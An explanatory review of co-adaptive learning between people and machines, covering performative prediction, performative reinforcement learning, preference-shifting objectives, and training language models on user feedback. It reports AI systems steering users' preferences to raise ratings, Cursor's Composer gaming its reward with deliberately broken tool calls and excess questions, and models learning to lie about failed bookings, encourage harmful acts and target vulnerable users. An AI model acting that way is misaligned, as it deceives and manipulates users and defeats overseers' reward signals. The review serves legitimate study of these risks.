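People's tracking improved more over a run with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001). With 14 people, this is the smallest p-value the test can give, and it requires every one of them to have improved more with the slow decoder. The direction of the effect is therefore about as clear as a study this small can make it. Madduri had already tried three speeds in a pilot and found that only the fastest made control worse. The main experiment used the two extremes, so it doesn't show the speed at which updating becomes too fast. It also didn't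 test a fixed decoder or one slow enough to hold people back.

To measure people's own learning, Madduri estimated how each participant turned what they saw (the target's position and velocity, and the cursor's errors in both) into muscle activity. Within a run, this relationship changed less with the fast decoder than with the slow one. Participants also tracked worse with the fast decoder, which suggests that they hadn't simply found a good strategy early. Madduri attributes the smaller change to the fast decoder changing too quickly for people to match it. The estimates also showed that the fast decoder and its user were further from the combination that would give perfect tracking.

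People tracked better in the second half of the session than in the first. The decoder started from random weights in every run, so the improvement must have come from people carrying something over from one run to the next.

Madduri also varied the penalty on large weights. A higher penalty gave a decoder that amplified muscle signals less, so people worked their muscles harder. Their tracking improved about equally with both penalties. With the lower penalty, some participants relaxed and kept the cursor at a similar speed, some worked as hard as before and moved it faster, and others did a bit of both. Madduri identified these groups by eye, so they are only suggestive. A designer who looked only at tracking error would have missed how hard people had to work with each decoder.

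In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues model the user and decoder as players in a game, and they say this model predicted the outcome of their experiment. It correctly predicted that the decoder's speed would matter and that the penalty would change people's effort without harming their tracking, though these predictions were about direction rather than size. The model also implied that starting the decoder with all its weights negative instead of positive could lead people to reverse the way they used their muscles, but the experiment found only subtle differences.

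### Two kinds of speed

A fast machine helped people in the bar game but hindered them with the muscle-controlled cursor. The main difference is that the machine in the bar game always followed the same rule, while Madduri's decoder kept changing its rule. At its fastest, the bar game's machine copied every movement at once, and because that rule stayed fixed, people could learn what would happen when they moved. At the decoder's fast setting, each update moved the weights most of the way towards whatever suited the last 18 seconds, including any accidental twitches. A movement that had sent the cursor left could then do something else a few seconds later.

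Couraud and colleagues (2018) found a related trade-off in *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system*. They changed the direction in which each muscle's activity moved a cursor and let the machine correct part of the resulting error. In simulations, a low machine gain (a small correction each time) gave the smallest final errors, but adaptation was slow and incomplete. A high gain sped up adaptation but amplified noise. Tests with people supported these findings, and the researchers proposed varying the gain to combine the advantages of both.

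Müller and colleagues' mid-range result and De Santis's simulations both fit this pattern. In the simulations, a fairly broad range of interface rates worked well for a user with a given learning rate. But Madduri notes that many of the best decoders for implanted electrodes adapt rapidly. Their users may be more experienced than the newcomers in the forearm study and so learn at a different pace. How often a machine changes can matter as well as how much. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments let skills develop much as they do with a fixed decoder.

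### When the person's action is a grade

Participants in these experiments were doing a task, not grading a machine, and the screen showed them at every moment how well it was going. Chasnov and colleagues also chose the quantity that people were trying to reduce, and it stayed the same throughout. A robot vacuum's owner, by contrast, has to decide whether the floor is clean enough, reacts once an evening at most, and may want something different next month. The bar game took 10 to 14 minutes, so it can't show what happens when tastes change or people get tired of responding.

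The finding most likely to carry over is that people act on how a machine reacts to them. Suppose a vacuum cleans for 20 minutes, its owner wants 30, and it always moves halfway from its current time to the time requested. An owner who asks for 30 minutes gets 25, but one who has noticed the pattern can ask for 40 and get 30. That owner is leading the vacuum, much as the participants led the fast machine, and if the vacuum takes the request literally, it will record a preference for 40 minutes instead of 30.

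The steering result needs more care because the machine in the third experiment had a goal that conflicted with the person's, and an agent that learns only from praise has no such separate goal. A designer could easily add one, for instance by also rewarding the vacuum for receiving few complaints. Suppose the vacuum can vary how many questions it asks after each thumbs-down. If longer questionnaires lead the owner to complain less, the same trial-and-error method would lengthen them. Not bothering to complain would be a sensible choice for the owner each evening, and the floor could stay dirty. None of these studies tested such a case, but the method in the third experiment could find this strategy without information about what the owner wants.

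## If the loop settles, has the agent learned what the person wanted?

Once a vacuum and its owner have settled, the owner asks for what they already get, so the training log gives the designer no reason to change anything. The designer also can't tell from the log whether the vacuum learned what its owner wanted or the owner's preferences shifted to match what the vacuum did. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, deals with this problem for programs that make forecasts, and newer work extends it to agents that act.

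### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. The review *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces concern about such forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

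*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the data that appear when a model with settings θ is in use. That model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss, or error score, on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data that its own use would bring about.

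Companies commonly respond to shifting data by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data, deploy it and start again. A stable model is one that this process leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the conditions fails, in some cases retraining never settles. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, much as a road fills up when a traffic forecast describes it as empty. Retraining then makes the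 forecast alternate between 0 and 1 for ever.

When a forecast affects the outcome, the optimal forecast can differ from the true chance. In a version of a coin example from the same paper, a coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, which is also the true chance once the forecast is out. The optimal forecast is about 83%, which overstates the resulting true chance of about 77%. Its expected squared error is still lower than the stable forecast's (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

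Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a program can score well. It can learn, by fitting current conditions better, or it can steer, by moving people towards conditions where a good score is easier to get. *Performative Power* (2022) applies this distinction to firms and concludes that a firm with enough power over its users can steer them towards producing data it prefers.

### Fifteen, twenty or thirty minutes

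The same split appears with a person's ratings. Let x be how long the vacuum cleans each evening, in units of 15 minutes, and t how long the owner would currently like it to clean. The owner's rating is

t·x − x²/2,

which is highest when x equals t. The owner's taste follows what they are used to, so t = 1 + 0.25x. This is the earlier two-number model with a = 1 and b = 0.25, plus a rating. The owner originally wants 15 minutes.

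Suppose a designer retrains the vacuum repeatedly, each time setting x to the current t and then letting the taste adjust. Starting from no cleaning, x goes to 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, and settles at 4/3, or 20 minutes, with a rating of 0.89. Each round reduces the distance from 4/3 by three quarters. Perdomo and colleagues' condition holds easily, since ε is 0.25 and both γ and β are 1.

An agent that accounts for its own influence substitutes the formula for t into the rating and gets x − x²/4. The rating then peaks at x = 2, so the vacuum cleans for 30 minutes and scores 1.0.

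| Cleaning each evening | Taste this leads to | Rating by that taste | Rating by the original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18.75 minutes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 20 minutes (stable) | 20 minutes | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 30 minutes (optimal) | 22.5 minutes | 1.00 | 0 |

By the owner's original taste, the highest-scoring policy is worth no more than leaving the vacuum in its dock. Its gain over the stable policy comes entirely from steering the owner's taste. If the owner's taste stayed at 20 minutes, the longer clean would lower the rating from 0.89 to 0.67, but the shift in taste adds 0.33. Even the changed owner, who now wants 22.5 minutes, would rate a 20-minute clean higher (1.11) than the 30-minute clean they get.

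The rating can be rewritten as t²/2 − (x − t)²/2, where the second term measures how far the vacuum misses the owner's taste and the first depends only on the taste. The steering vacuum misses by 7.5 minutes but scores higher overall because it moves the owner toward a taste that makes them rate everything more highly. If the owner scored only the miss, the stable policy would also be optimal. Both ways of scoring rank the vacuum's options identically at any given taste, so the owner's choices can't show which one is right. The case for steering depends on comparing ratings the owner gives when their tastes differ.

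A stronger effect on taste makes the problem worse. If t = 1 + 0.6x, retraining still settles, at 37.5 minutes. But the score of an agent that counts its influence is x + 0.1x², which grows without limit as the vacuum cleans for longer. Perdomo and colleagues prove that their condition for retraining to settle doesn't rule out a score of this shape.

They also prove that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how strongly the loss responds to the data. For a vacuum that can clean for at most 30 minutes, with the original effect of 0.25, the bound is 15 minutes and the actual gap is 10. The bound limits how much the designer loses by settling for stability, but it gives the owner no similar protection. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable solutions can be far from optimal and identify conditions under which a program can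 safely minimise the performative loss directly. That is useful to a forecaster whose loss measures what everyone cares about, but in the vacuum example, closing the gap would harm the owner by their original standard.

Stability is also much easier to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a designer can collect current data, retrain and see whether the model changes. The same data don't show how a different model would do once people had reacted to it, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well models generalise when people react to them, and finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, an app's existing users make its predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

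### When the policy changes the task

A household robot also affects which situations come up. An owner who expects the vacuum at eight may start clearing the floor at half past seven and become fussier about corners. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, model both effects by letting the rewards and the transitions (the probabilities of moving from one state to another) depend on the policy in use. Write V(π, π′) for the value of following policy π in the environment that π′ brings about. A policy π is stable if it maximises V(·, π), with the environment held fixed at the one π brings about. It is optimal if it maximises V(π, π), where the environment changes with the policy.

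They show the difference with one state and two actions, such as skipping an evening and cleaning. If the vacuum skips a fraction θ of evenings, skipping earns ½ − εθ and cleaning earns ½ + εθ. Cleaning earns more whenever the vacuum sometimes skips, so the only stable policy is always to clean, which averages 0.5. With ε at 0.2, a vacuum that skips one evening in four averages 0.525, because the owner appreciates cleaning more when it doesn't happen every evening.

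Stability is clearly the better aim under the advantage model behind COACH. If an owner's grades exactly equal the advantage of each action under the current policy, they average zero whatever the policy is, so all policies tie for optimal. Under a stable policy, no action would earn a positive grade, so for a single decision, the vacuum always takes the action the owner values most.

Retraining is less stable for an agent than for a forecaster. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the best plan is usually to take only the best action in each state, even if it is only slightly better than the others. Suppose an owner likes some variety, so that cleaning is worth 0.6 − p more than waiting when the vacuum cleans with probability p. If the vacuum always cleans, waiting becomes better, so retraining makes it always wait. Cleaning then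 becomes better, and the vacuum switches back and forth forever as it is retrained.

Mandal and colleagues add a regulariser, here a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit frequencies, which makes it costly to concentrate on one option. In the variety example with a single decision, the best response becomes

new p = ½ + (0.6 − p)/(2λ).

p settles for any λ above ½, and with λ at 1 it settles at 0.53. The penalty distorts the result somewhat. Without it, the balance point is 0.6, and a larger λ moves p closer to an even split.

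Their main theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p measure how sensitive the rewards and transitions are to the policy, and γ is now the discount factor. The proof is harder than for forecasts because a change in the transitions also changes which visit frequencies are possible. With ten states, fixed transitions, ε_r at 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.5, λ has to exceed about 120. At 0.9 it has to exceed about 76,000, and a penalty that large would swamp any ordinary reward. Agents that look far ahead are again the difficult case, as they were for Knox and Stone.

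Mandal and colleagues also prove that, for a suitable λ, the settled policy is close to stable and close to optimal by the original, unpenalised score. The error bounds shrink to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive, so the guarantees are tightest when people hardly react to the agent.

These are worst-case bounds, and the simulations went better. In them, one program steered a figure across a grid while others could overrule it for a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9 and λ at only 1, retraining failed when the other programs reacted very abruptly to small changes in policy, but settled when they reacted more smoothly. When the learner worked from samples, more samples brought it closer to the stable policy. The proof for that case assumes that the current policy already visits the situations that matter for the next one, which may not hold for a vacuum that never cleans at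 dawn and so gets no ratings for doing it.

### Reaching the optimal policy

Earlier work on performative reinforcement learning aimed for stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time. The method tests slightly altered versions of the current policy, each in the environment that version produces. It uses the differences in score to estimate which direction of change raises the score, then takes a small step in that direction while keeping the probability of every action above a minimum.

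In the rating example, the vacuum might start at the stable 20 minutes and try 18.5 and 21.5. If it measured both before the owner's taste changed, each would score 0.88 and it would stay at 20. If it waited for the taste to adjust, the scores would be 0.85 and 0.92, and it would start moving towards 30 minutes. Waiting reveals the reward for steering the owner's taste, even though it looks like good experimental practice. The machine in the third bar-game experiment steered people in much the same way.

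The guarantee needs smooth reactions, a policy that visits every state often enough and a regulariser that outweighs the environment's sensitivity. The regulariser rewards varied choices, and the policy is optimal for the score that includes it. In a simulation, Chen and Huang's method did better than repeated retraining. The number of trial evaluations grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy, so a tenfold improvement takes about 10,000 times as many. One owner could never sit through that many trials, though a company could spread them over many users. The theory also assumes that the same policy always brings about the same environment, but an owner who has lived with long cleans for a month may not go back to their old taste.

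### Whose judgement counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person an agent should serve. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, consists of

- a set of states s and a set of actions a
- a set of cognitive states θ, which cover anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
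- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state
- a transition function that gives the probability of the next s and the next θ, given the current ones and the agent's action.

Any reward function that the person could come to have can be used to evaluate any moment, including moments when the person was in a different cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all of these reward functions.

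In the paper's main example, a program can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this −100, but the exposure turns him into a believer, who rates it +100. The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a believer, while the believer always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. A program that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it gains by converting him.

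Carroll and colleagues point out that a designer who treats θ as part of the state and uses ordinary reinforcement learning must still decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. They argue that the most natural choice, the current θ, again leads the agent to convert Bob.

They compare eight objectives. The table applies these to the vacuum with t = 1 + 0.25x, assuming the vacuum runs for a long time and can clean for at most 30 minutes. The vacuum keeps to one cleaning time under every objective except the myopic one.

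| Objective | Judgement that counts | Cleaning each evening | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's taste at each moment | 30 minutes | Rewards influence |
| Final | The taste at the end, applied to the whole period | 30 minutes | Rewards influence |
| Initial | The taste at the start | 15 minutes | Locks in the starting taste |
| Natural shifts | The tastes the person would have had without the agent | 15 minutes | Gives up on improving on those tastes |
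| Constrained real-time | Each moment's taste, but the agent may not alter how tastes develop | None | Rules out almost any action |
| Myopic | The current taste, one step ahead | Settles at 20 minutes | Overlooks later costs |
| Privileged | One taste that somebody has declared correct | Depends on that taste | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every taste the person could reach | Between 15 and 22.5 minutes | May permit only inaction |

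Carroll and colleagues associate the real-time objective with recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. They prove that, when a person can switch irreversibly from one reward function to another, an agent with this objective will cause the switch if it looks far enough ahead and the average reward after the switch is higher than any it could get before. They also list TAMER under this objective, but TAMER looks only one step ahead, so its incentives are closer to those of the myopic objective.

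The final objective is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives no weight to the person's earlier objections, so a program pursuing it would convert Bob even if it had only one step in which to act. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual training of language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, which can reward flattery. Later experiments with simulated users support this concern.

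Judging an agent by a person's initial tastes removes the direct reward for changing them, but the agent may still influence the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves the initial Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates each step at −10. If Bob is already a believer when the program learns his tastes, it will keep him one and convert him again if he recovers. Periodic retraining may not help, because a believer asks for more of the same.

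The natural-shifts objective allows for a person growing up or changing their mind, but only as much as they would have without the agent. The constrained version also bans any influence on the person. Every minute of cleaning changes the owner's taste a little, so under this version the vacuum can't clean at all.

Like retraining, a myopic agent influences the owner without gaining from it. Its short horizon rules out schemes that need time to work, but also makes it ignore delayed harm. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait brings more reward now but makes users distrust later recommendations. An agent that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon does not.

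Carroll and colleagues propose their own method, ParetoUD, which first keeps only the policies that every reachable version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. It then removes any policy if another remaining one is better for some versions of the person and worse for none. Having the vacuum clean for 30 minutes passes the first test, because the original owner is indifferent between that and no cleaning, but fails the second, because every version of the owner prefers 22.5 minutes. For Bob, only inaction passes, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

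All eight assume that a person's judgement at a given moment is clear, but often it isn't. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six comparisons in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. No agent was adapting to these people. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning, while others varied at random. An agent should ignore random variation, but a considered change of mind is a reason to follow the later answer. Choices alone often don't show which has happened.

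### Is it wrong to change what someone wants?

According to Carroll and colleagues, most earlier work tried to remove every incentive to influence people. Tomašev and colleagues treat rewards for acting against a user's true preferences as a failure of alignment. ParetoUD is more permissive because it accepts influence that no version of the person objects to. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that this is still too cautious. They think that because people work out what they want partly by using things, influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, and that designers should govern it instead of trying to prevent it.

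The vacuum example supports the claim that influence is unavoidable, since even the stable policy moves the owner from 15 minutes to 20. But the stable vacuum changes its owner as a side effect of doing what they ask, while the one that cleans for 30 minutes changes its owner because that raises its score. A designer shouldn't conclude that an agent should be rewarded for influence even though some influence is unavoidable.

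Kanwal and Tran propose that an agent should increase a person's well-being within five constraints. It should not set short-term wants against deeper values, and the person should endorse the outcome at the end. The agent should limit how far and how fast it changes the person, compared with some baseline. It should not add to their factual errors, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

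The constraints have to work together. Later endorsement is not enough. The owner who ends up wanting 20 minutes endorses getting 20, but the converted Bob also endorses his conspiracy theories. The rule about factual errors would protect Bob, if somebody can establish the facts. A limit on change needs a number. For example, if the vacuum may shift its owner's taste by at most 4.5 minutes, it can clean for up to 18 minutes. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits, the baseline or the measure of change, so for now their proposal is closer to a list of decisions for designers than to a method.

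Education is a hard case for anyone who wants to avoid influence, because changing the pupil is often the purpose. A child who finds reading dull may come to love it after a year with a good tutor. At the start, the child would have skipped the lessons, so an agent that served only those initial preferences would skip them too. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching program with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. That seems sensible, but it assumes that the tutor's influence is good, which can't be established by the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example can look welcome if the story changes but the numbers stay the same.

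When an agent changes someone's habits, the person may have asked for the change. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. If the assistant orders the food, it breaks the agreement, but if it refuses, it overrides an adult's decision about her dinner. If the later Alice prefers fast food to having no assistant, ParetoUD may let her veto the help the earlier Alice wanted. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, because leaving someone alone may preserve the problem.

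One response is to ask people how they want to change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express such wishes directly, and suggest using reward functions that score the change from one cognitive state to another. This would separate a smoker who wants help to quit from Bob, who never asked to become a believer. But it would also group Derek, who did want to be a poet, with the smoker, and the child, who never asked to love reading, with Bob. The rule against factual errors separates the child from Bob, but it doesn't apply to pure matters of taste, such as how clean a floor should be.

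## What happens when language models are trained on their users' reactions?

A company that trains a language model on its users' reactions also has to decide whose judgement counts, partly by choosing which reactions to turn into rewards. Cursor, a code editor built around language models, started with whether programmers pressed the Tab key to accept a suggestion. The suggestions come from a model, also called Tab, that predicts a programmer's next change as they type and can show it in the editor. Jain (2025) describes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company retrains this model throughout the day on the suggestions that people accept and reject. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

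### When to show nothing

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Often the programmer's next action can't be predicted, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

Suppose the designers want a suggestion to appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. They can give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

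0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average at p = 0.4 but loses 0.15 at p = 0.1, so the model does better to show it in the first case and show nothing in the second. To set the threshold at a different chance c, the rewards would be 1 − c and −c. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

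A separate filter could also keep bad suggestions from users. A programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, in 2022 found a small statistical model with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead changed the model that makes the suggestions so that it would produce fewer bad ones.

The update has the same form as COACH's, with this reward in place of the trainer's feedback. It needs on-policy data, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, a round averages 25 to 33 million requests, so one programmer's habits hardly affect the next version. The robot vacuum, by contrast, adapts to a single owner.

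Some independent evidence suggests that fresh data helps. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained two copies of the same starting model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions, then gave each copy to randomly chosen users. The copy trained on recent conversations scored 10.6% higher on user engagement.

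Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

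If a model simply withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, its acceptance rate would rise by 27%. Nearly all of the gain could therefore come from withholding unwanted suggestions rather than from better suggestions. Withholding them was the purpose of the reward, and programmers probably welcome it. Jain gives no margins of error and doesn't say whether the two models had comparable users.

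RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with open software. The team altered a coding plugin to report whether a user accepted a suggestion by pressing Tab within ten seconds. They had too few users, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model about 20 times its size. This is good evidence that the software works and that a model can learn to score higher with a fixed judge, but it may be harder to learn from a person who gets used to the suggestions.

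### Composer and the penalties it avoided

Cursor's Composer takes on longer jobs. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete it. Companies mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they had added training on real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

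Each round begins with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's interactions with the current version. The software turns people's responses into rewards and updates the model. The company then tests the new version to check that it isn't worse in some unexpected way. If it passes, the company releases it to users. A round takes about five hours.

In a live A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often after this training. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. Whether an edit lasts is a better measure than whether the programmer accepted it, because the programmer has had time to find fault with it. Cursor also tracks the fraction of an agent's changes that remain after fixed periods. The drop in complaints is harder to interpret, because silence is ambiguous, as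 it was with Cobot's users. The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues report no margins of error.

They say more about reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In the first of two cases, Cursor's software discarded any example with an invalid tool call, the kind of command an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

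Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and has a 20% chance of success. A valid call then earns −0.6 on average. A broken call is discarded, which affects the update no more than a reward of 0 would, so it scores better than a valid one. Tab learns to show nothing when its chances are poor for the same reason, but its designers wanted that. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

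In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions too often, though asking them is often useful. Part of its reward came from the quality of its edits, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edit to penalise. The model therefore learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse option, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

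### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, but is also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score. Real users trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

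That condition was false in both of Cursor's own cases. A programmer who asked for a fix and got a broken command was presumably annoyed, but the software discarded that example. The team noticed the fall in editing because it was tracking how often the model edited, not because of the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the broken calls.

A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Real users help expose a hack if it bothers them and the company records their annoyance separately from the reward. They are much less useful if they can't see what the agent did, or if they like it. For example, a programmer will eventually run the code and find out whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot whether their novel is any good has no such test.

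### Learning from one person's corrections

Cursor averages the reactions of a large number of users. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from a handful of people, or even one, while they use OpenClaw, an agent that works on their own computer. The system's training signals come from what happens after the agent acts, such as a user's reply or a program's output.

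The evaluative signal is a score from a separate judge model, which reads the agent's action and what followed. The judge scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. For example, a user who asks the same question again is probably dissatisfied, so the judge should give −1.

The directive signal also carries information about what to change. Suppose the user writes "you should have checked the file first". The system then

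1. has the judge decide whether the message contains a useful correction
2. has it rewrite the correction as a short hint
3. adds the hint to the original request and has the model rescore its earlier reply, word by word
4. moves the model towards the probabilities it gives when it has the hint.

If the first word of a hasty edit had a probability of 0.6 without the hint and 0.1 with it, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is about −1.8. The system caps such differences (at 1 in the experiments with personal agents) so that one badly worded hint can't have too large an effect. The method resembles the one in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, which used the user's complaint where OpenClaw-RL uses a hint. When training a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor similarly inserted a reminder at the point where the model had made a mistake.

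Corrections are informative but rare. A reply like "Thanks, looks good" provides a score but no hint about what to change, so Wang and colleagues combine scores and hints from corrections in one update.

The updates are asynchronous. Answering users, judging replies and training the model run separately, so none has to wait for another to finish. A user can ask a new question while the judge is still scoring the previous answer. The model that answers users is updated only at set points, so each reply comes from a single version. As a result, some reactions refer to a slightly older version than the one being trained. The update accounts for this with the same kind of weighting as Deep COACH, but limits the weighting's effect.

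The experiments with personal agents used simulated users. A language model, Qwen3-32B, played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who used the agent for schoolwork based on simple maths problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in their opening messages. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met the user's preferences three times in a row, and averaged the results over five trials.

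| Method | Sessions, one model shared by all three | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stores notes and leaves the model alone) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (similar) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combination clearly beat either signal alone. But with one user per model, retraining was no faster than keeping notes about what the user liked, and for the student it was slower (19.2 sessions, against 13.4 with the note-keeping system Mem0). Another advantage of notes is that a person can read and delete them. In favour of retraining, Wang and colleagues point out that notes take up space in every later request.

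These simulated users had fixed preferences and never got tired. Some preferences were easy to satisfy without doing the job well. The teaching assistant considered grading detailed enough once it reached 100 tokens, so padding could meet the standard. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can pick up a simple stylistic preference from ordinary conversation within a couple of weeks of daily use. It can't show what would happen if the student began to write like the model's answers after seeing a hundred of them.

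The system ran a training step after every 16 samples, whereas each Tab update drew on millions of requests. Training on so few samples lets the agent adapt to one person quickly, but it also gives far more weight to what that person happens to reward.

### When some users reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a user rewards something harmful. They used simulated users, partly because testing on real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Micah Carroll also led the work on Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes, and these experiments test a related worry on actual language models.

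They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked with simulated users, who gave some replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those labels and repeated the process until the average rating stopped rising. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

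- In therapy-like chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users who wanted to book a ticket couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In the simulation they enjoyed it and then rated the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
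- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model could discover it only through random variation in its replies. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Most people don't want a therapist who recommends drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a small share of users who rewarded such advice. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

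A simple calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, while the other 2% do the opposite. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each group the response it rates +1 averages 1. The gain is only 0.04, but no low ratings offset it, because the users who get good advice never find out what the others are told.

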